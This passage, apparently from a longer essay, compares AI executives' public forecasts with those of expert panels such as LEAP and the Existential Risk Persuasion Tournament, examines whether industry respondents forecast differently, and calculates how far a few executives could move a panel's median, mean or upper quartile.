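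Elon Musk's forecast is easier to judge. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Asked a month later how long it would be until AGI, he replied "Next year". By December 2025 he was saying that AGI might arrive in 2026 (Gizmodo, 2025, *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026*). At Davos the following month he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of 2026 and would "definitely" arrive by 2027 (Business Today, 2026, *Davos 2026*).

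In January 2026 Musk still described "smarter" AI as yet to come, so he evidently didn't think it had arrived on time. Over 21 months, his predicted date moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 or 2027. One could dispute what "smarter" means, since in July 2025 an AI system from Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, and few adults could do that.

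Demis Hassabis has been more cautious, and his forecasts are harder to grade. In January 2025 he said that AGI was "probably a handful of years away", and Axios quotes him defining AGI as "a system that's capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can". In August he gave a range of five to ten years. At Davos in 2026, he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 percent. None of these forecasts can be judged yet. Even in 2030, the last one will provide little evidence about his skill, because a 50 percent forecast gets the same Brier score, 0.25, whether or not the event happens.

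Altman also told a German newspaper in 2025 that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models "that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports this in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, but that headline is a much larger claim, because a machine can do something humans can't without surpassing human intelligence in general.

AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions, has reached similar verdicts. In September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed three executives' forecasts as missed: Amodei's on code, Altman's on agents and Musk's on AI smarter than any human. It listed Hassabis's as pending. Only 5 of its 11 entries were settled, and the one hit was a forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

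### Panels and surveys have mostly erred the other way

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd mentions that respondents to the 2022 ESPAI didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could certainly do so by 2024.

Better evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various risks, and they were offered incentives for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including some questions about AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

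| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than a single unlikely event, but they are not four independent tests, because the same general improvement in language models was behind all of them. Most participants also made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had changed many people's expectations.

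The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

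The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, has underestimated AI too. In November and December 2025, the institute asked the panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, about five years earlier than the panel had predicted. The institute concluded that the 2026 question would resolve at 33 percent or higher.

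But the set had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four leading models had earlier solved one problem each, or three different problems in total, whereas GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to two solved problems. That was too low, but the gap of 19 percentage points is only three problems.

Twenty-three percent of LEAP's experts expected AI to saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030, leaving almost no room for improvement. The benchmark's maintainers declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026. This doesn't formally settle the panel's question, which has its own criteria, but the majority appear to have greatly underestimated the pace of progress.

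LEAP also asked about a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. At the time, the longest tasks that any model could complete with 80 percent success took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an estimate of 3.1 hours.

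The forecasts aren't wrong yet, because the question asks for the best result by the end of December and they are still a little higher than Mythos's figure. They would be too low if progress continued at anything like its recent rate. Anthropic describes a doubling roughly every four months, which would bring the figure to about 12 hours at the end of 2026. A result that high may be hard to measure, since METR has said that Mythos is near the limit of what its present tasks can measure.

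#### A survey of people who expected fast progress

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast the coming year. Most of the 421 participants came through its newsletter and posts on X. They tended to be early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organization, compared their median forecasts with the results.

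| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
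| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some details weaken the comparison. The organizers updated several starting values after OpenAI's o3 model did much better, so not everyone saw the same values. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and stronger models than the one tested might have scored higher. Still, the benchmark forecasts were accurate overall, though one predicted faster progress than occurred.

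These forecasters underestimated revenue more than anything else, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI. The survey gave them an OpenAI revenue figure from August 2024. By December the companies' combined revenue rate was around $6.4 billion, and it then grew almost fivefold in a year. An executive at one of the companies would have known the current figure and the orders for the next few months, so if inside information improves any forecasts, it should improve forecasts of revenue.

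### Why the two records are hard to compare

It is hard to tell from these forecasts whether executives are too fast and experts too slow, or which group was closer, because the groups answered different questions. No known forecast by Amodei or Musk gives a probability for a score on MATH, and the 2022 tournament had no question about what share of code AI would write. The tournament's participants also had to forecast three years ahead in 2022, whereas Amodei was forecasting six months ahead in 2025, when much better models were available.

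Vague wording makes forecasts harder to grade. Even a panel's questions can leave room for judgment. One tournament question, for example, depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The grader's choices matter much more with executives' remarks. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy extended Amodei's deadline to the end of 2025, but it settled the dispute about scope against him by applying his forecast to "all software code". Redwood made the opposite choice about scope.

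Graders do the same to people outside the industry. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, so people should stop training them. The AI Forecast Ledger marked the forecast as missed because the number of radiologists grew. The number of radiologists is a good test of his advice about training, but it doesn't show whether software had become better at reading scans.

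Nobody has a complete list of what executives have predicted, and people remember the forecasts that suit them. The Ledger logs what it calls the loudest predictions, which favors bold ones, and bold forecasts fail more often. Executives, however, tend to remember their successes. Amodei told an audience in March 2025 that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted models would earn billions of dollars and help with programming within five years. If they did, the forecast was impressive, since models could then barely write a coherent paragraph, and it is the kind of success that Todd credits to the companies' leaders. But Amodei chose which old predictions to mention, and he gave no probabilities for them.

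Rolling deadlines are another difficulty. Axios remarked that predicting AGI in a few years is convenient, because most people will have forgotten the promise by the time it comes due and the speaker can make it again. A survey panel keeps the old forecast on record next to the new one.

"Among the most right" is a reasonable impression of the executives' record, but it is not a measurement. They were right that AI would improve very fast, when many experts doubted it. Their specific deadlines have mostly been too early, but too few have passed to estimate by how much.

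### When executives forecast their own plans

Some of these predictions are partly announcements. An executive who predicts how much of a company's code AI will write can also tell the staff to use AI more. Redwood points out that Anthropic's employees may use Claude as much as possible to learn how to work with it and to test the product, and that this raises the share of AI-written code without making engineers much more productive. Redwood's author guessed that even at 90 percent the gain would be less than a doubling. (A reader found this surprising and expected at least a fourfold gain, unless the quality of the code had fallen.)

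The company may also decide whether the forecast came true. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It may well be right, but it relied on its own measurements. The same problem applies to Amodei's statement in March 2025 that Anthropic's models might reach its third safety level that year, because Anthropic decides when a model has reached a level.

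Outsiders' forecasts can also depend on such decisions. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would go from medium to high, and it did. Forecasters gave a 40 percent chance of a rise for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April, so the question had no answer. Some respondents had reasoned that OpenAI would be reluctant to report higher risks. An OpenAI executive would have had an obvious advantage on these questions, more from knowing the company's intentions than from understanding the technology.

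People who use a survey may want to know a company's intentions, since its plans to spend money or automate research affect what happens next. But a plan is not independent evidence that it will work. If the head of a company predicts an automated researcher by some date, the forecast is most informative about what the company will try to do, and it would be more convincing with a definition that outsiders could check. Redwood similarly is inclined to believe precise claims in Anthropic's technical documents, which it distinguishes from Amodei's remarks in interviews. Anthropic's more careful figure for merged code was lower than its leaders' public estimates.

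### Would leaving out executives make a slow panel slower?

Excluding executives would probably have made expert panels less accurate, if it changed the result at all. In most of their known errors about AI benchmarks, panels expected slower progress than occurred, and removing people who give earlier dates would tend to move the aggregate later. The size of the effect depends on how many executives there are and how the organizers combine the answers. The record so far gives no reason to expect exclusion to make a panel more accurate.

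Organizers can't rely on executives' optimism to balance the other members' errors, because opposite errors cancel only when they are about the same size. If the other members are two years too late on one question and correct on the next, optimistic executives would improve the survey's answer to the first question and worsen its answer to the second. In the same year, the AI Digest's forecasters underestimated progress on cybersecurity and overestimated it on software bugs.

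In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, both on the four AI questions and on two climate technologies, hydrogen and carbon capture. This optimism made the experts more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on the climate technologies. Adding more optimists to the panel because they seemed to know more would therefore have helped only with the AI forecasts.

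Panels may also stop underestimating AI progress. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. If panels catch up with actual progress, including executives would introduce error rather than offset it. Organizers could correct a panel that underestimates progress without executives, by comparing its answers with a simple extrapolation of the trend, which the tournament's median failed to beat, or by recruiting outsiders who expect fast progress. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast benchmark results well without running AI companies, although those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

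Todd says the companies are most worth hearing on specific capabilities in the near term. That is a better reason to include executives, and it may also apply to revenue. The public record can't confirm his point, because executives have rarely answered such questions in a form that anyone could score, and their best-known forecasts are about AGI and human-level intelligence.

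## Do industry respondents forecast differently from other experts?

Employees of AI companies mostly did not forecast faster progress than professors in the first three rounds of LEAP, though we would expect them to if a stake in AI made people predict early dates. Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry members and policy specialists and found only small differences, few of them statistically significant. In their view, this challenges the popular beliefs that economists tend to be skeptical about AI and that employees of AI companies tend to be optimistic.

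This result gives some support to keeping industry people on panels, but it rests on a single count of significant differences, and most of the industry members don't work for the companies whose heads make the famous predictions.

### Thirty-two differences out of 408

Murphy and colleagues used the 14 questions on which one direction clearly meant faster progress. Many of these covered several dates and requested low, middle and high estimates, which made 68 forecasts. The researchers compared the four groups in pairs on each forecast, and with six pairs this made 408 comparisons. For each one they ran a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks both groups' answers together and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher. They counted a difference as significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that the test gives a false alarm about one time in 20 when the groups don't differ.

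Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8 percent) were significant. Chance alone would produce about 20, although Murphy and colleagues call the result similar to what chance would produce. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about one time in a hundred, which would suggest that the groups differ somewhat.

The comparisons are far from independent, though. A panelist who expects many robotaxi trips in 2027 probably expects many in 2030 too, and each group appears in three of the six pairs, so an unusual set of economists would affect half of the comparisons. False positives therefore tend to cluster. As a rough guide, if all the forecasts on one question rose and fell together, there would be only 84 separate comparisons (14 questions times six pairs). The number of significant differences would then typically differ from its expected value by about 10, and 32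 would be unremarkable. A permutation test would give a better answer. The analyst shuffles the group labels among the panelists, keeping each person's answers together, and counts the significant differences again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the count reaches 32.

Even if we knew whether the 32 differences were due to chance, we wouldn't know whether industry respondents forecast differently, because only 204 of the comparisons involve them. If all 32 differences were among these, industry would differ from the other groups in about 16 percent of its comparisons, about three times the rate expected by chance. If the differences were spread evenly across all comparisons, the rate for industry would be about 8 percent. The total also doesn't show the direction of the differences, some of which could come from industry members who expected slower progress than the economists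 did.

#### How large a difference could the tests have missed?

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparing parts of the panel gives the tests less power to detect real differences. The second round had 57 industry members and 60 economists. By a rough calculation, a single comparison between groups of that size would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if Cliff's delta were about 0.3 or larger. Cliff's delta is calculated by pairing every industry member with every economist, then subtracting the share of pairs in which the industry member's forecast is lower from the share in which it is higher.

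For comparison, the gap between experts and the public on robotaxis was 0.26. The median expert predicted that robotaxis would provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 12 percent. Most people would call that a substantial disagreement, but a single test comparing industry respondents with economists would fail to detect a gap of that size about a third of the time.

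A consistent difference would still be easy to detect across so many questions. The same kind of test found significant differences between superforecasters and the experts as a whole in 31 percent of the 68 forecasts. If industry members had differed from the other groups that often, about 63 of their 204 comparisons would have been significant. The smaller groups would reduce that number somewhat, but all six pairs together had only 32 significant differences. Industry members as a whole were therefore probably not much more bullish than everyone else on most questions. They may have been slightly more bullish on most, or much more bullish on a few.

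LEAP asked its panelists when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. According to LEAP's second-round report, all the expert categories, including industry, gave similar forecasts. Individual experts still disagreed widely. The median expert put the chance at 60 percent by 2040, but a quarter said 30 percent or less and another quarter said 81 percent or more.

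### Few of them work at the leading companies

Only 20 of the 76 industry members work for one of the five leading AI companies. Many of the others presumably have less to gain from talk of imminent AGI and less access to unreleased models. If the 20 differed from other experts by 0.4 and the remaining 56 did not differ at all, averaging all 76 together would shrink the gap to about 0.1, which a single comparison would detect only about one time in six.

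The tests make the problem slightly worse because they omit the survey weights, which roughly double the influence of staff at the top developers.

The weights can be used as an indirect check, because doubling these employees' influence should shift the panel's results if their views are very different. Murphy and colleagues found that the typical shift in the experts' median was zero and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the forecasts were spread. This is only weak evidence that the employees' views are similar to those of other experts. The same weighting also reduced the influence of people with ties to effective altruism and changed the balance of ages and regions, so the effects could have canceled out. A median also moves little when a few people at one end count for more.

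Comparing staff at the leading developers directly with everyone else would be more informative, even with only 20 people. It could show whether their forecasts differ greatly from the others', though the sample would be too small to detect a modest difference.

### Industry experts and economists on growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference between economists and people who work on AI. The investment newsletter was summarizing this study when it accused some respondents of promoting their own financial interests. Respondents gave overall forecasts and forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress up to 2030, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP). "AI experts" are the industry and policy respondents together.

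| Forecast of annual GDP growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The AI experts stand out only in the later period, and mostly under rapid progress. They weren't noticeably more confident than the economists that rapid progress would happen. The middle half of the AI experts gave it a 5 to 20 percent chance, compared with 7 to 20 percent for the middle half of the economists. An employee who wanted to promote the industry would presumably start by exaggerating what the technology will be able to do, and there is little sign of that here.

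Industry respondents and economists disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and economists have professional reasons to expect a smaller effect. In their written explanations, economists most often pointed out that earlier technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, took decades to raise productivity. Superforecasters and the public, who do not work for AI companies, also forecast higher growth under rapid AI progress than economists did.

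The AI experts' other answers don't look like consistent promotion either. Assuming rapid progress, their median forecast for total factor productivity growth (growth that more workers and more capital don't explain) around 2050 was 2.5 percent a year, the same as the economists'. GDP can grow faster than that if companies invest heavily, so the AI experts' productivity and GDP forecasts are compatible, though some respondents may not have checked one against the other. In their overall forecasts for 2050, the AI experts predicted less disruption to work than the economists did, expecting 60 percent of adults to be working or looking for work, compared with the economists' 58.3 percent.

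Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between the groups are small compared with differences within them. They also conclude that the experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they disagree about AI's effects, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. This may explain why their study gives some support to the popular belief about skeptical economists and LEAP gives little. Most of the questions in LEAP's comparison were about capabilities and adoption, and none were about economic growth.

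The study had only 27 industry respondents, too few to support firm conclusions about industry. The researchers didn't weight the AI experts' answers and caution that the results describe the people they recruited, not the wider profession.

### Communities of belief

Older surveys suggest that the community a researcher belongs to may matter more than the employer. In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences, one devoted to human-level AI and two covering AI or machine learning more generally. Respondents at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and expressed less uncertainty. This looks like a selection effect, since people probably attend such a conference because they think human-level AI is achievable, whoever employs them.

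Interest in the subject can also affect who replies. Murphy and colleagues report that in Müller and Bostrom's early survey, people who worked on theoretical AI were more likely than others to respond and to worry about AI's negative effects. Later surveys, including Baobao Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, broke down their results by respondents' backgrounds but did not use those backgrounds to correct for who had replied.

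"Industry" is a poor label because it covers both the founder who left a university because she thought AGI was near and the engineer who wanted a better salary. If a survey includes many such engineers, its industry respondents will forecast much like everyone else. That result will be accurate for the sample but a poor guide to how founders forecast.

### The gap between the panel and the executives

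Murphy and colleagues compare their panel's forecasts with public statements by Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, and conclude that the median expert expects much less progress than the company leaders do. They concede that the statements can't be compared directly with LEAP's questions. Both points are fair, but the comparison is much stronger for some statements than for others.

The evidence of a difference is strongest for Musk. In August 2025 a user on his social network wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and Musk replied that the estimates were "about right". LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2 percent between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if the recent trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of 4 percent or more. The median forecast conflicts with the end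 of all jobs however the terms are defined. Musk also wrote in December 2024 that the probability of AI exceeding the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 was about 100 percent.

Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Murphy and colleagues compare this with the same panel forecast of white-collar jobs. Amodei's statement seems gloomier than the panel's view, but unemployment also depends on how many people are looking for work and on other kinds of jobs. Amodei said only that AI "could" have this effect, whereas the panel's median is a best guess.

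It is unclear how far Hassabis's forecast differs from the panel's, because he gave no date. He said that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps ten times faster. The panel's experts gave a 32 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and someone could agree with both forecasts. Altman said in January 2025 that AGI would "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's current term as president, which ends in January 2029, but his forecast can't be compared with others until he says what would count as AGI.

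LEAP's closest equivalent to a question about AGI also has a problem, because the average expert's 23 percent for the rapid scenario in 2030 is a predicted share of panelists' votes rather than the probability of that scenario. The institute first reported the figure as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The predicted share and the probability can differ widely. An expert who was certain the world would be closest to the moderate scenario, but expected a quarter of the panel to disagree, might answer 25 percent for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance.

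The comparison is also between the median of a large panel and a few quotations that became well known because they were bold, and some panel members made bold forecasts too. In January 2025 Hassabis said that Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem and that the world would see the result within a year or a year and a half. When LEAP asked about this in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027. But one expert in ten, or almost 30 of the 277 in that round, gave a chance of about 45 percent or more. If Hassabis had joined the panel, his forecast might well have been high, but it would not have been the only high one.

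He had some influence on the panel's answers to that question without joining it. Panelists who gave high forecasts cited his remark more often than any other reason. Several who gave low forecasts dismissed it, and one wrote of "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". On other questions, panelists cited Amodei's prediction about AI-written code and Musk's about self-driving cars as reasons to expect slower progress. Experts evidently already take executives' forecasts into account, whether as reasons to expect faster or slower progress, so excluding executives from a panel doesn't remove their influence on its forecasts.

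### Why might executives and their employees differ?

If executives do forecast faster progress than the typical employee in LEAP's industry group, they may believe something different from their staff. This could be because they know more, because founding an AI company attracts the most optimistic people, or because their stake has shaped their judgment. Alternatively, they may hold similar beliefs but speak more boldly in public, or they may be answering a different question. "AGI" in an interview can mean much less than LEAP's rapid scenario, which includes Pulitzer-quality novels and new cures for cancer.

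Differences in definition would be the easiest to investigate. A survey organizer could take an executive's own statement, such as Amodei's about systems better than almost all humans, agree with the executive on what would make it true, and ask the panel to forecast the same outcome. If the panel's forecast were close to the executive's, the apparent disagreement would have come mostly from different definitions.

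To tell whether executives believe their public forecasts, researchers would need the executives' private answers to questions that their employees had also answered. If Altman's private forecasts resembled those of OpenAI's engineers, only his interviews would differ from theirs. If his private forecasts matched his interviews, the result would be harder to interpret, because he might be repeating his published position, as some economic forecasters seem to do in anonymous surveys. Employees could provide a cleaner test. Some of the researchers on LEAP presumably also talk about AI's future at conferences and online, and the institute could check whether they predict earlier dates in public than they do on the panel. That would measure the effect of having an audience without requiring executives to take part, although an engineer's audience is smaller and has less money to invest.

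LEAP could also compare people's forecasts before and after they change jobs. Over three years, some of its academics will probably join AI companies, and some industry members will leave. If people forecast faster progress after they join, the job or their stake in the company has probably changed their minds, though they will also have learned things that outsiders don't know. If those who join already expected faster progress than their colleagues did, selection is the better explanation for any difference between industry and academic forecasts. The comparison would work only if enough people moved.

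None of this evidence exists yet, so LEAP's comparison suggests only that working in the AI industry, with whatever shares and loyalties come with it, doesn't by itself make people privately forecast much faster progress than professors and policy researchers do. That is a good reason not to remove all 76 industry members on suspicion of bias. The comparison is weaker evidence about the 20 who work at the leading companies, and it gives almost no indication of how Amodei or Musk would answer the same questions.

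## How far can a few executives move a panel's result?

Nobody knows how Amodei or Musk would answer LEAP's questions, but we can work out the most that their answers could change the results. A handful of executives can barely move the median of a large panel, however absurd their answers are. This largely supports the usual argument for letting them take part, which is that a few people can't matter among hundreds of other experts. But executives can have a larger effect on averages and on small panels, and the argument overlooks how one member can influence the others.

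### Medians

Suppose a panel has *m* executives and *n* other members, and it forecasts the year of some milestone. Assume the worst, that every executive names a very early year. The panel's median is the year with half of all the answers, (*n* + *m*)/2, on its early side. The executives take up *m* of those places, which leaves room for only (*n* − *m*)/2 of the others. As a share of the others, that is

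(*n* − *m*) / 2*n* = 1/2 − *m*/2*n*.

So the median moves from the middle of the others' answers to a point that a somewhat smaller share of them fall below. If the executives' dates are all earlier than the new median, only the number of executives affects the size of the shift, so a forecast of next week has the same effect as one just earlier than the new median. If their dates lie between the new median and the old one, the shift is smaller than the formula gives. The median stops limiting the executives' influence when *m* reaches *n*, because they can then put it wherever they like.

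LEAP doesn't publish a count of executives, so these estimates use subgroups whose sizes are known. If the 12 TIME honorees among the 339 experts all answered lower than everyone else, the median would fall to about the 48th percentile of the other experts' answers. If the 20 employees of the five leading companies did the same, they could move it to the 47th percentile, and all 76 industry members could move it to the 36th. On a panel of 12 people, 4 executives answering this way would move it to the 25th.

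The table converts these shifts into forecasts, using the quartiles that Murphy and colleagues published. On the first three questions, a high answer means faster progress, so the median moves up by the same number of percentiles. On the last question, a low answer means faster progress, so the median moves down by that number. The figures are based on the assumptions that answers are evenly spaced between the quartiles and that the published distribution represents the other members' answers reasonably well.

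| Question | Published median | 12 of 339 | 20 of 339 | 76 of 339 | 4 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | 62% | 63% | 72% | 81% |
| The same by 2030 | 20% | 22% | 24% | 37% | 50% |
| Robotaxis' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 21% | 23% | 32% | 40% |
| Change in US white-collar jobs, 2025 to the end of 2030 | +2% | +1.6% | +1.2% | −1.5% | −4% |

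Twelve or even 20 determined optimists would change these results too little for most readers to notice. The median might not move at all, since people tend to answer in round numbers and many may have chosen exactly 60 percent. Seventy-six optimists could change the forecast from more white-collar jobs to fewer. The 4 executives on the small panel could change its result even more.

We can't make a similar table for the date of AGI from LEAP's published summary. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a median of 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The outer dates appear to describe the typical expert's own uncertainty rather than the spread between experts. If so, we can't use them to work out what date a quarter of the experts would consider too late.

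A real group would shift the result less than this, because its members don't all answer on the same side. If three-quarters of the 76 gave fast answers and the rest gave slow ones, the shift would be half as large, and the forecast for 2040 would be about 66 percent instead of 72. LEAP's weighting has the opposite effect, because it counts staff of the top developers about twice. They have 16 percent of the total weight, so if they all answered low, they could move the median to the 40th percentile of the other panelists' answers. The industry group as a whole has a quarter of the weight and could move the median to the 33rd percentile of everyone else's answers in the same way.

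### Averages

A mean gives extreme answers much more influence. Suppose 95 people put the chance of some event at 2 percent and 5 people put it at 80 percent. The median is 2 percent. The mean is

(95 × 2 + 5 × 80) / 100 = 5.9 percent,

so five people have nearly tripled the panel's answer.

There are compromises between the two. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *N* people together, takes the *N*th root and turns the result back into a probability. The next table shows each method's result when the five answer 80 percent and when they answer 99.9 percent.

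| Method | Five people at 80% | Five people at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Mean without the top and bottom 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Mean without the top and bottom 2% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Mean | 5.9% | 6.9% |

Trimming works only if the organizers cut a share of answers from each end at least equal to the executives' share of the panel. On the panel of 12, they would have to drop the top four and bottom four answers, leaving four people. The geometric mean of odds seems a good compromise when nobody is certain, but a probability of 100 percent means infinite odds, so one person who gives it makes the whole panel's answer 100 percent, even on a panel of 100. Similarly, one answer of zero makes the panel's answer zero. This could happen in practice, since Musk has publicly given about 100 percent for AI exceeding all human intelligence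 combined by 2030. An analyst who used the method would have to cap extreme answers first, and the result would then depend partly on the cap chosen.

Executives can shift an average of dates less than extreme skeptics can, because no one can forecast a date earlier than today, but a skeptic can name a year centuries away. If 95 people's answers average 2060 and five executives say 2028, the executives lower the mean by only 1.6 years. If 99 people's answers average 2060 and one skeptic says 2500, the skeptic raises the mean by 4.4 years.

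LEAP is mostly safe from this problem, except on its scenario questions, where it averages the answers. If 12 of the 339 people had answered 100 percent for the rapid scenario while the others averaged the published 23 percent, the average would have been about 26 percent. It would have been about 28 percent with 20 such people and about 40 percent with 76. The median answer was 20 percent, and by the same rough method as before, 76 such people could have raised it only to about 26 percent. The pooled distributions that Murphy and colleagues publish, which combine the range of outcomes each expert considers possible, also behave like averages.

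Survey organizers' choices can move a result far more than executives can. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, points to an AI Impacts survey in which the median date for full automation differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about "tasks" or "occupations". No plausible number of executives could move a large panel's median that far. One of LEAP's authors replied that people can reasonably think the two questions are different. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found evidence that the figures for tasks have been reported far more widely, and argues that the lack of a single combined result left room for selective interpretation.

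### The most extreme quarter

Reports on expert surveys often describe the high and low forecasts as well as the median. A few executives affect these figures more than they affect the median. One such figure is that the top quarter of respondents gave a Millennium Prize Problem at least an 81 percent chance of being solved by 2040.

If *m* executives give higher answers than the *n* other panelists, the whole panel's percentile *p* equals the others' percentile *p*(1 + *m*/*n*). The shift is proportional to *p*, so the upper quartile moves one and a half times as many percentile points as the median. With 12 executives, the upper quartile of 81 percent would become about 83 percent, and with 20, about 85 percent. With 76, it would rise above 95 percent, because almost everyone in the top quarter would be from industry. On the panel of 12, the 4 executives would fill the top quarter and the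 next place below it.

The top tenth of a panel of 339 is only 34 people, so a few dozen executives could supply all of the panel's boldest forecasts without changing the median much. A journalist who then wrote that "a quarter of experts think this is very likely" would mostly be reporting the executives' view without saying so.

### Influence on the other members

These calculations assume that the executives don't change anyone else's answer. Suppose the other members would have given a median of 2050, and each moves a tenth of the way toward a well-known executive who says 2028. The median falls by 2.2 years, far more than the executive's own vote could shift it on a large panel.

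Experiments show that seeing other people's estimates can change a group's result. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had students in Zurich estimate geographical facts and crime statistics several times. Students who saw other people's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group didn't become more accurate. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that the effect depended on who was connected to whom. When everyone had equally many contacts, groups became more accurate because people with good estimates changed them less than people with bad ones. When one person was connected to everybody, the group moved toward that person's estimate, which helped only if the estimate lay in the direction of the truth.

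A famous chief executive in a committee room is probably closer to the second arrangement. But the participants in these experiments were estimating things they had no strong views about, and AI experts may be harder to move. Murphy and colleagues note that debate generally didn't resolve disagreements in the institute's 2022 tournament, where participants worked in teams. This is one reason LEAP has no teams or discussion, so an executive can't argue with the other members or impress them, at least within the survey. A Delphi study hides names, which should keep members from deferring to a title, but they could still be persuaded by an argument that only an insider could make.

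#### Reading the same announcements

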